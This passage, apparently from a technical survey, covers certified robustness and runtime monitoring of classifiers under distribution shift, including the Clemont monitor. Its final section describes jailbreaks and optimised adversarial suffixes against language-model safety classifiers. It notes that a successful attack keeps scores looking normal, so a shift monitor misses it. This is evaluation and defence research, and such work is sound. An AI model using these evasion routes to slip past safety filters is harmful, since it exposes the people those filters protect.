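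For example, suppose the one-feature classifier is always correct, and we add a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each input. The noisy versions of two inputs $d$ apart have a total variation distance of $d/0.2$, so shifting the inputs by 0.01 on average lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise itself reduces accuracy from 100 to 95 percent, so the guaranteed accuracy after the shift is at least 90 percent. Wider noise would reduce the loss from a shift but lower the starting accuracy.

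On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues certified a ResNet-110 against two kinds of colour change, each of any size, by discarding the information that the change would alter. For hue shifts, which rotate every colour around the colour wheel by the same angle, they rotated each image's colours by a random angle before classifying it. This makes all hue-shifted versions of an image equivalent, and the network's certified accuracy was 87.9 percent. For changes in the balance of red, green and blue, they kept one of the three channels at random and reached 87.1 percent.

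These guarantees are narrow. The distance between two images is infinite unless one is a recoloured version of the other, so the 87.9 percent figure doesn't cover fog or even a slight blur. The distance between examples with different labels is also infinite, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change in the share of dogs from 50 to 51 percent, however similar the photographs are.

The guarantee also concerns accuracy. The method can make answers less consistent, because the classifier draws new noise each time and can give two different answers to the same photograph.

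### Keeping part of the failure allowance in reserve

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit that a new error will probably not exceed. Given $K$ errors from independent trials and an allowed failure probability of $\alpha$, the limit is the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $(K+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. If the next trial comes from the same distribution, its error is at most this limit with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

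Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use a version of conformal prediction that allows for a change in the distribution. They study the movements of physical systems such as aircraft and robot arms. Their method predicts the rest of a movement from its start and calculates how safely the system will satisfy a rule.

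In one example, a simulated F-16 must stay at least 60 feet up. The random height noise has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the old flights and 3.5 feet in the new ones. Zhao and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 20 percent, used 2,000 old flights and estimated the total variation distance at 0.142. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 1,601st smallest error as the limit. Their formula uses the 1,885th, which leaves about 5.8 percent of the old errors above the limit and reserves 14.2 percent for the shift. This amounts to fixing the bound $p + t$ at 20 percent and solving for $p$.

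In 50 repetitions of this test, only the adjusted limit achieved the intended 80 percent success rate. Zhao and colleagues also tried a more cautious method that sets limits on individual parts of the prediction, and it reached 80 percent even without the adjustment.

If the total variation distance reaches the allowed failure probability, none of that probability is left and the method gives no finite limit. The method also needs much more data as the distance approaches that point. For an allowed failure probability of 0.001, it needs at least 999 old trials if nothing changes, and at least 9,999 if the distance may be as large as 0.0009.

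The same method works with other measures, known as $f$-divergences, which average a function of the ratio between the two densities:

$$D_f = \int f\!\left(\frac{v(x)}{u(x)}\right) u(x)\,dx.$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}|z-1|$ gives the total variation distance. Choosing $f(z) = (z-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which limits the new failure rate to

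$$p + \sqrt{\chi^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

For the shift in the one-feature example, $\chi^2$ is 0.09 and this limit is again 19 percent. For a rate of 0.1 percent to stay below 0.2 percent, $\chi^2$ can be at most about 0.001. Changes this small can have a total variation distance of up to about 0.016, which is 16 times what the first bound allows.

The calculation needs only one number per trial, so it could also be used for a classifier. The number could be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, measured after a disturbance. If the adjusted limit is below zero, the classifier is correct with at least the required probability.

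### Learning the change from examples

A provider may know that fog is likely but have no distance that measures the change it makes to an image. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) train a generative model to produce the change. The model takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$ and returns an altered version of the image, for example with more or less fog. The verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the correct label to every version the model can produce with $\|z\| \le \delta$.

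To do this, Wu and colleagues join the generative model and the classifier into one network whose input is $z$. The generative model ends with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, for each colour value, which makes 3,072 sigmoids for a CIFAR-10 image. Most verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces, so the method starts with loose straight-line limits around each sigmoid. If the verifier finds an apparent failure that the real sigmoids couldn't produce, the method tightens the limits around that point and tries again.

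The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the method could certify within 20 minutes each, for classifiers with ordinary training.

| Collection | Change | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
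| MNIST | Shear (slanting the digit) | 76 | 4 | 0 |

The remaining images include some on which the verifier ran out of time, so not all of them are failures. The rows also aren't directly comparable, because $\delta$ has no fixed meaning outside the generative model. The model rescales it for each image, and a value of 0.2 may represent a lot of fog but very little blur.

Training on the expected change increased the share of images that the method could certify. For shear at $\delta = 0.1$, the method certified 87 percent of 500 images after such training, compared with 74 percent after PGD training and 62 percent after ordinary training.

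Each proof by Wu and colleagues covers changes to one known image, although they describe their subject as distribution shift. This is local robustness in which the generative model, rather than the usual radius, defines the allowed changes. The share of images certified therefore still depends on which images arrive, and covering a change in that mix would require a further guarantee, such as a total variation bound.

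Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generative model. Earlier theory shows that, if training goes well enough, the model can probably generate an image close to each real altered image. But the guarantee covers only images the model can produce, and a classifier might still mislabel a real foggy photograph just outside that set. They suggest having people check the generated images, and note that collecting examples of a new change can be expensive. Their classifiers are also smaller than a ResNet.

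### Answering only where the training data settle the label

In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for any new input distribution, however far it is from the training distribution. They assume that the correct labels follow a rule in a known class. The classifier keeps every rule in the class that fits all the training data, answers when those rules agree on an input, and abstains when they don't. The true rule is always among those kept, so every answer is correct.

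In the one-feature example, suppose the true rule switches once from class 0 to class 1. The switch must then lie between the training points 0.4 and 0.7. The classifier can safely answer 0 up to 0.4 and 1 from 0.7 upwards, and it abstains in between. To guarantee the right label even if a disturbance of just under 0.05 has already altered the input, it must also abstain between 0.35 and 0.4 and between 0.7 and 0.75.

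A change in the inputs can still make the classifier abstain more often. Without the extra margin for disturbances, it abstains on 30 percent of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, but on 50 percent of those between 0.6 and 0.8.

Balcan and colleagues predict this effect with a ratio. Suppose training leaves only rules that disagree with the true rule on at most a share $r$ of old inputs. They calculate the share of new inputs on which any of these rules might disagree, divide it by $r$, and take the largest value as $r$ varies above a small minimum. In the one-feature example, the remaining switches lie within $r$ of the true one, so the classifier abstains in a band up to $2r$ wide. If the true switch is near 0.7, the ratio is 2 for the old inputs and 10 for inputs between 0.6 and 0.8. With the same training data, the classifier could therefore abstain five times as often on the new inputs.

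Guaranteeing correct answers doesn't require any knowledge of the new distribution, but predicting how often the classifier abstains does. The main difficulty is the assumption that the true rule belongs to a given class. Nobody can write down a class of rules that certainly includes the correct way to label photographs and is narrow enough to be useful. A large neural network can fit almost any labelling, so for most new photographs you could find two networks that fit all the training data but disagree, and the classifier would abstain almost everywhere. Balcan and colleagues give an efficient method for linear rules, but leave open how to do the same for neural networks.

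They also relax the assumption that one rule labels everything correctly. The classifier can keep every rule whose error rate on the training data is at most a chosen limit, and answer only when all of those rules agree. This keeps more rules, so the classifier abstains more often, and someone still has to choose the limit.

### Finding out how much the inputs have changed

Each of these methods needs something that is hard to know before deployment: the size of the change, examples of it, or a class of rules that contains the true one. Zhao and colleagues estimated the size for a robot arm by collecting 800 movements from each distribution, calculating the prediction errors, and comparing smoothed curves of those errors. They did this to validate the method, and say the size can be treated as a tuning parameter in practice. The 2025 extension to groups of drones, *Distributionally Robust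 Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, says the size is often not known exactly beforehand. If someone merely picks the size, the guarantee holds only if that choice is large enough.

Sometimes a provider knows a limit on how much the inputs will change. For example, the classifier that is robust on 99 percent of cats and 90 percent of dogs fails on 5.5 percent of an equal mix. If the provider knows that dogs will never exceed 90 percent of the animals, and that the photographs within each class won't change, then $c$ is at most 1.8 for any increase in the share of dogs. The second bound then limits the failure rate to 9.9 percent, close to the true maximum of 9.1 percent, while the total variation bound gives 45.5 percent.

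Checking local robustness requires no labels, so a provider can also run a verifier on a random sample of unlabelled inputs from actual use and count the failures. If the verifier can settle every case, the fraction that fail is an estimate of the new failure rate, and it requires no bound on the shift. But the provider can do this only after those inputs start to arrive.

Estimating the distance between the two distributions is much harder. One can train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it labels 60 percent of new inputs and 40 percent of old inputs as new, the total variation distance is at least 0.2. But a better classifier might find a larger difference, and the guarantees require an upper limit on the distance.

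Very small distances are hard to detect even with the best possible classifier. If the total variation distance is 0.001, no classifier can correctly tell old inputs from new ones more than 50.05 percent of the time on an equal mix. Distinguishing that from guessing takes about 3.8 million tests. A change this small can still double a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

Comparing the samples directly doesn't work for photographs, because two samples almost never contain the same image, so the samples would seem to have a distance of 1 even if they came from the same distribution. One could group similar images and compare the groups, but dividing each of the 3,072 colour values into just "dark" and "bright" already gives $2^{3072}$ groups, almost all of which would be empty in any sample.

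The Wasserstein distance has a similar problem. In general, the error of an estimate from $n$ samples shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 10 features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many samples. Photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would make estimation easier, but nobody knows how many.

Reducing each input to a single number avoids this difficulty. The robot-arm study used prediction errors as these numbers. The distance between the distributions of the numbers can't exceed the distance between the distributions of the full inputs, and the guarantee can use the first distance if the number alone determines whether the system fails. For a classifier's accuracy, however, the number usually depends on the correct label, which is missing for new inputs.

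Even perfect knowledge of the new inputs wouldn't reveal their labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines what a learner can achieve with labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones. It considers three assumptions: the two input distributions are similar, some rule in the learner's class has a low error on both, and each input has the same label probabilities in both. The paper proves that the third assumption isn't enough to guarantee success, even when combined with either of the others. This result holds for every learning algorithm that sees no new labels.

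A one-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old inputs are the even hundredths from 0 to 0.98, with class 0 below 0.5 and class 1 from 0.5 up. The new inputs are the odd hundredths from 0.01 to 0.99, with the classes reversed. No input has changed its label, because none occurs in both sets. The share of inputs in any interval differs by at most 2 percentage points between the sets, so a rule that switches class only once can barely separate the old inputs from the new. But a rule that switches from class 0 to class 1 at 0.5 classifies every old input correctly and misclassifies every new one.

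Real labels rarely alternate like this, so it is often reasonable to assume that they don't. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the task, because no amount of unlabelled data can confirm it. The impossibility result doesn't affect requirements that only compare a classifier's answers with each other.

A provider can therefore include the limit on the change in its promise, for example by guaranteeing that the failure rate will stay below 0.2 percent as long as no input becomes more than twice as likely. Tests before deployment can support that conditional promise, but whether the condition holds depends on the inputs that arrive later. A sample of those inputs can reveal a large violation of the condition but can't rule out a small one.

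## Checking robustness while the classifier is in use

Once a classifier is in use, its provider can see the inputs it receives and the answers it gives. The provider can then check whether similar inputs received the same answer and whether the inputs still resemble those used in testing.

### Robustness of a single run

Gupta and colleagues apply the robustness condition to a run, which is the finite list of inputs that a classifier has received together with its answers. A run $(x_1, z_1), \ldots, (x_n, z_n)$ has runtime robustness if

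$$\text{for every } i, j \le n: \quad d_X(x_i, x_j) \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ d_Z(z_i, z_j) \le \delta.$$

When the answers are classes, this means that no two inputs within the radius of each other got different classes.

Suppose the one-feature classifier, which switches at about 0.6946, receives the inputs 0.30, 0.72, 0.41 and 0.95, and the radius is 0.05. It assigns them classes 0, 1, 0 and 1. The closest two inputs with different classes are 0.41 and 0.72, which are 0.31 apart, so the run is robust so far. If the next input is 0.69, the classifier assigns it class 0, although 0.72 is only 0.03 away and was assigned class 1. The run then violates the requirement, and no later output can change that.

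Gupta and colleagues prove that every run of a globally robust classifier is robust. Global robustness covers every pair of inputs, including the pairs in the run. But a robust run doesn't imply that the classifier is globally robust. Given any robust run, one can change the classifier so that it gives different answers to two similar inputs that haven't arrived yet. The run stays the same, but the changed classifier isn't globally robust.

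For this second part, Gupta and colleagues assume only that there are infinitely many possible inputs, which isn't quite enough. The proof also needs two different unseen inputs within the radius of each other. Such a pair always exists when the features are real numbers. But if the inputs are whole numbers and the radius is 0.5, no two different inputs are similar, so every classifier is globally robust.

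The definition of runtime robustness contains no probabilities, so it requires no assumption about the input distribution. The class boundary also causes no violation until similar inputs arrive on both sides of it. Runtime robustness therefore avoids both objections that Gupta and colleagues raise against offline requirements. However, it covers only the inputs received so far, so the next input can still produce a violation even after ten thousand without one.

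### Searching the earlier inputs

Clemont, the monitoring tool that Gupta and colleagues built, stores every input and the classifier's answer. When a new input arrives, Clemont searches for earlier inputs within the radius that got a different answer, and returns all of them as evidence for a person to examine. In the example above, it returns nothing for the first four inputs and returns 0.72 when 0.69 arrives. Clemont needs only inputs and answers, so it works even if the network's parameters are secret.

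The search has to finish before the next input arrives, while the store keeps growing. The simplest method, brute force, compares the new input with every stored one, which takes time proportional to the number of stored inputs times the number of features.

An index lets a search skip most of the stored inputs. A k-d tree, for example, repeatedly divides the input space in two, so a search can ignore regions that are too far away. Most indexes don't support adding inputs one at a time, and rebuilding the index after every input would take too long. Clemont therefore collects new inputs in a small buffer, which it searches by brute force, and rebuilds the index only when the buffer is full. A larger buffer makes rebuilding less frequent but slows down each search.

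Gupta and colleagues also developed a method for the $l_\infty$ distance that never rebuilds an index. It divides each feature into intervals as wide as the radius, which splits the input space into cells. A binary decision diagram, a compact way to store a yes-or-no function, records which cells contain earlier inputs. If the new input's cell and all the neighbouring cells are empty, no earlier input is similar. Two inputs in the same cell are always within the radius of each other, but inputs in neighbouring cells may not be, so Clemont compares those directly. With a radius of 0.05, for example, feature values of 0.66 and 0.74 lie in neighbouring intervals but are 0.08 apart.

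Under the $l_\infty$ distance, two inputs are close only if they are close in every feature. Clemont can therefore divide the features into groups, search each group on a separate processor thread, and keep only the earlier inputs that every search returned.

The fastest method depends on the data. Gupta and colleagues compared speeds on HIGGS, a data set with 10.5 million entries, using 12 or 24 features and made-up answers. Decision diagrams were fastest with few features and a large radius, but slowest on image data as the number of features grew. In the tests of real classifiers, which involved at most 48,800 inputs, brute force was usually fastest. Gupta and colleagues write that it was fastest in every category, but on CIFAR-10 they report 1.87 milliseconds per image for a tree search with 16 threads and 3.71 for brute force.

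### Violations in the experiments

Gupta and colleagues tested the networks that RobustBench ranked best and worst for each image collection, and deliberately altered some of the images in each run. To test individual fairness, they used records of people from three standard data sets and two pairs of classifiers, each with one ordinary classifier and one trained to be fair. The table gives the percentage of violations and the time per input for brute force.

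| Data | Inputs | Features | Ordinary or lowest-ranked | Fair or top-ranked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 3,100 | 94.8 | 19.6 | 3.7 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 3,100 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 5.5 ms |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 150,500 | 76.7 | 18.6 | 260 ms |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 31 | 0.0 and 2.9 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 0.3 ms |
| Adult (income) | 48,800 | 15 | 0.1 and 23.2 | 0.0 and 2.5 | 0.7 ms |
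| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,200 | 18 | 1.8 and 55.4 | 0.2 and 40.6 | 0.3 ms |

The table above converts Gupta and colleagues' image figures from fractions to percentages, because their column heading, "Violations (%)", is wrong for these figures. They print 0.948 and 0.196 for CIFAR-10, which as percentages would mean that attacks changed fewer than 1 percent of the weaker network's answers. RobustBench lists an ordinary accuracy of 93.68 percent and a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent for the stronger network, so attacks turn about 20 percent of its answers from right to wrong. This matches 0.196 read as a fraction. For the stronger CIFAR-100 network, RobustBench lists 75.22 and 42.67 percent, a difference of 32.6 points, which is close to the printed 0.316. The fairness figures must already be percentages, because a proportion can't be 55.4.

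The image percentages are probably shares of the altered images, not of all inputs. Clemont can report a pair only when its second member arrives. If each run contained one altered copy of every original, at most about half of the inputs could raise an alarm, so 94.8 percent could not be a share of all inputs.

The images were deliberately altered, so the figures can be used to compare networks facing similar alterations, but not to estimate how often violations would occur in ordinary use. The top-ranked networks did much better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They did hardly better on CIFAR-100, partly because the weaker network there comes from research on training against attacks and so isn't an ordinary network.

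The fairness figures reflect ordinary use more closely. With the second pair of classifiers, 55.4 percent of the COMPAS records resembled an earlier record that the classifier had labeled differently. Fair training reduced that share to 40.6 percent.

Gupta and colleagues also tested semantic robustness. They used the image model DINOv2 to turn each picture into a list of 384 numbers and measured straight-line distances between the lists. In most cases, stronger corruption led to fewer violations. They think this is likely because strong corruption moves a picture beyond the radius, so a different answer no longer counts as a violation. The violation rate can therefore fall even as the classifier performs worse.

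The largest network, for CIFAR-10, had 366 million parameters, far more than a tool such as VHAGaR or TwoSafe can verify. Clemont never examines the network, so its search time doesn't depend on the network's size. The time and memory it needs depend on the inputs instead. For 10,000 ImageNet pictures, brute-force search needed 64 GB of memory. The average search covered about 5,000 stored pictures and took 0.26 seconds, so searching a million would take roughly 50 seconds if the time stays proportional to the number stored. A provider could delete old inputs to save time, but would then miss any violation involving a deleted input.

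### Correct answers that raise alarms, and errors that don't

An alarm shows that two similar inputs got different answers, but not which answer is wrong, or whether either is. The one-feature classifier assigns the input 0.69 to class 0 and the input 0.70 to class 1. If the correct label changes at 0.695, both answers are right, but they still violate runtime robustness at a radius of 0.05.

Errors can also go unnoticed. If the correct label changes at 0.6, the classifier gives the same wrong answer to every input between 0.6 and 0.6946, so no two of these inputs form a violating pair.

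An attacker can avoid the alarm by sending only the altered version of a photograph. Clemont compares the altered picture with earlier inputs, and if the original isn't among them, there may be nothing similar. The monitor is better suited to catching someone who resubmits an application with small changes until the answer improves, because it has stored the earlier attempts.

An alarm also comes after the classifier has answered. The provider can hold back the newer answer until a person has examined the pair, but the older answer may have taken effect months ago. If the older answer was wrong, the provider can only try to correct its consequences.

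Changing a classifier's answers automatically requires more information than issuing warnings. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that only issue warnings about group fairness, for example when two ethnic groups receive loans at different rates. The same researchers have built separate tools that alter decisions to keep them fair, but those tools need exact probabilities for the inputs and outputs. Automatic correction of this kind therefore requires the assumption about the input distribution that runtime robustness avoids.

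### Why long runs produce violations

For any classifier with a boundary, violations become likely as a run gets longer. Suppose the inputs to the one-feature classifier are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the radius is $\epsilon = 0.05$. Two inputs form a violating pair if they lie on opposite sides of the switch and at most 0.05 apart. The probability of this is

$$2 \times \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} = \epsilon^2 = 0.0025.$$

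This probability is small for a single pair, but a run of $n$ inputs contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The expected number of violating pairs is about 1.1 for 30 inputs (435 pairs) and about 112 for 300 inputs.

The share of new inputs that raise an alarm grows more slowly than the number of pairs, because an input far from the boundary can't raise one. After 100 inputs, about 8 percent of new ones raise an alarm, and after 1,000 inputs about 9.8 percent do. The share approaches 10 percent, the share of inputs where the classifier isn't locally robust. If the input distribution stays the same, the provider therefore sees roughly the same failure rate over a long run as an accurate offline test would have found.

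A shift in the input distribution can make violations far more common. When the inputs are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, a random pair violates the requirement with probability 0.0625, 25 times as high, and six or seven inputs are enough for one expected violation. Gupta and colleagues call runtime robustness "immune to data distribution shifts", which is true only in the sense that the definition still applies and the monitor still gives correct results.

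Unrelated photographs, by contrast, are almost never within the usual radius of each other, even in a long run. A violation is most likely between nearly identical pictures, such as an original and an altered copy, or two pictures of a still scene from the same camera. A run of unrelated photographs without any alarms is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

For classifiers with few features, as in lending, a requirement that allows no violations would eventually fail. A provider could instead limit the share of new inputs that raise an alarm. The provider could also let the classifier abstain near its boundary and exclude abstentions from the comparison. A classifier that meets the version of global robustness that allows abstention, for the same radius, would then never raise an alarm.

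### Watching for a change in the inputs

A provider can also monitor the input distribution to check whether offline test results still apply. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studies this for classifiers that detect harmful messages to a language model. The monitor needs no correct labels because it uses only the classifier's score, the estimated probability that a message is harmful.

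It saves the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and compares them with an equal number of the most recent scores. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the share of reference scores that are at most $s$, and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ the same share for the recent scores. The monitor calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_s \big|F_{\text{new}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big|,$$

and raises an alarm if $D$ exceeds a threshold. If the inputs to the one-feature classifier move from an even spread between 0 and 1 to an even spread between 0.6 and 0.8, 60 percent of the old inputs lie below 0.6 but none of the new ones do. In a large sample, $D$ is then about 0.6, compared with a total variation distance of 0.8. $D$ can never exceed that distance, so it can't provide the upper limit on the shift that a guarantee needs.

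Leong tested four classifiers. Two are based on DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and the other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, have 8 and 9 billion. Each test consisted of 500 harmless messages followed by 300 messages of a new kind. There were five kinds:

- paraphrases of harmful requests
- requests rewritten in Singlish, an English-based language of Singapore
- harmful passages inside long, harmless texts
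- jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) from public collections
- harmful requests followed by a string of text that an attack had optimised to lower the DeBERTa score

With two window sizes and 20 repetitions, this gave 800 tests.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800. In 694 of them, or 86.8 percent, the alarm came after the change, and there was no alarm on a parallel stream without a change. In the rest, there was an alarm before the change, on the unchanged stream, or both. With a window of 100, the alarm came on average 39.7 messages after the change. The delay varied with the classifier and the change, from 23.5 messages for DeBERTa with jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard with Singlish.

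The changes in these tests were easier to detect than most real ones, because nearly all the old messages were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. Even a perfect classifier would score the two groups very differently, so an alarm doesn't mean the classifier has become less accurate. For example, the test software cut each of the long texts to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300. The monitor still raised alarms, because the remaining harmless text scored differently from the reference messages.

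The change was also sudden and complete. In simulations of a partial change, at least 20 percent of the new messages had to come from the changed source for the monitor to detect the change in 80 percent of runs. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4 percent after about 930 messages. However, its false-alarm rate on varied harmless messages was close to 100 percent in one experiment and 6.6 percent in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

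The main method also raised false alarms, in 2 to 9.5 percent of the unchanged 500-message streams. If that rate held for every 500 messages, a service with a million messages would have 40 to 190 false alarms. The rate also depends on the messages in the calibration data. For DeBERTa, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent when the harmless messages came from several sources, including creative writing and computer code. Setting the threshold on similarly varied messages lowered it to 2.6 percent.

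A successful attack can leave the classifier's scores looking normal. Leong took 22 harmful requests whose added text had fooled DeBERTa. Most scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless messages, and DeBERTa's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The small number of requests was part of the reason, since Llama Guard's monitor also missed them in 26 runs, even though Llama Guard scored most of them as harmful. But more requests with the same low scores wouldn't necessarily help, because the monitor only detects changes in scores.

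After an alarm, the provider still has to decide what to do with the classifier. Leong tried a form of conformal prediction that returns a set of possible labels and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. The set was meant to include the correct label 90 percent of the time. Llama Guard's sets did so 89 percent of the time before the change, but only 17.5 percent of the time for paraphrased harmful requests.

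To correct for a shift, the method trains a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones, then gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new messages. The correction raised Llama Guard's figure by only 1.5 percentage points. The second classifier had thousands of features and only a few hundred examples, so it separated the two groups perfectly. All the old examples then got the same minimum weight, so the correction had almost no effect. The same thing happened with two of the other three classifiers.

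For the jailbreaks, reducing the features to 32 before this step raised Llama Guard's figure from 55.5 to 88.5 percent and ShieldGemma's from 69 to 89.5 percent. Leong did not measure the effect of this reduction for the other kinds of change. All the old examples in these tests were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the results don't show how well the correction works when only the wording of the messages changes.
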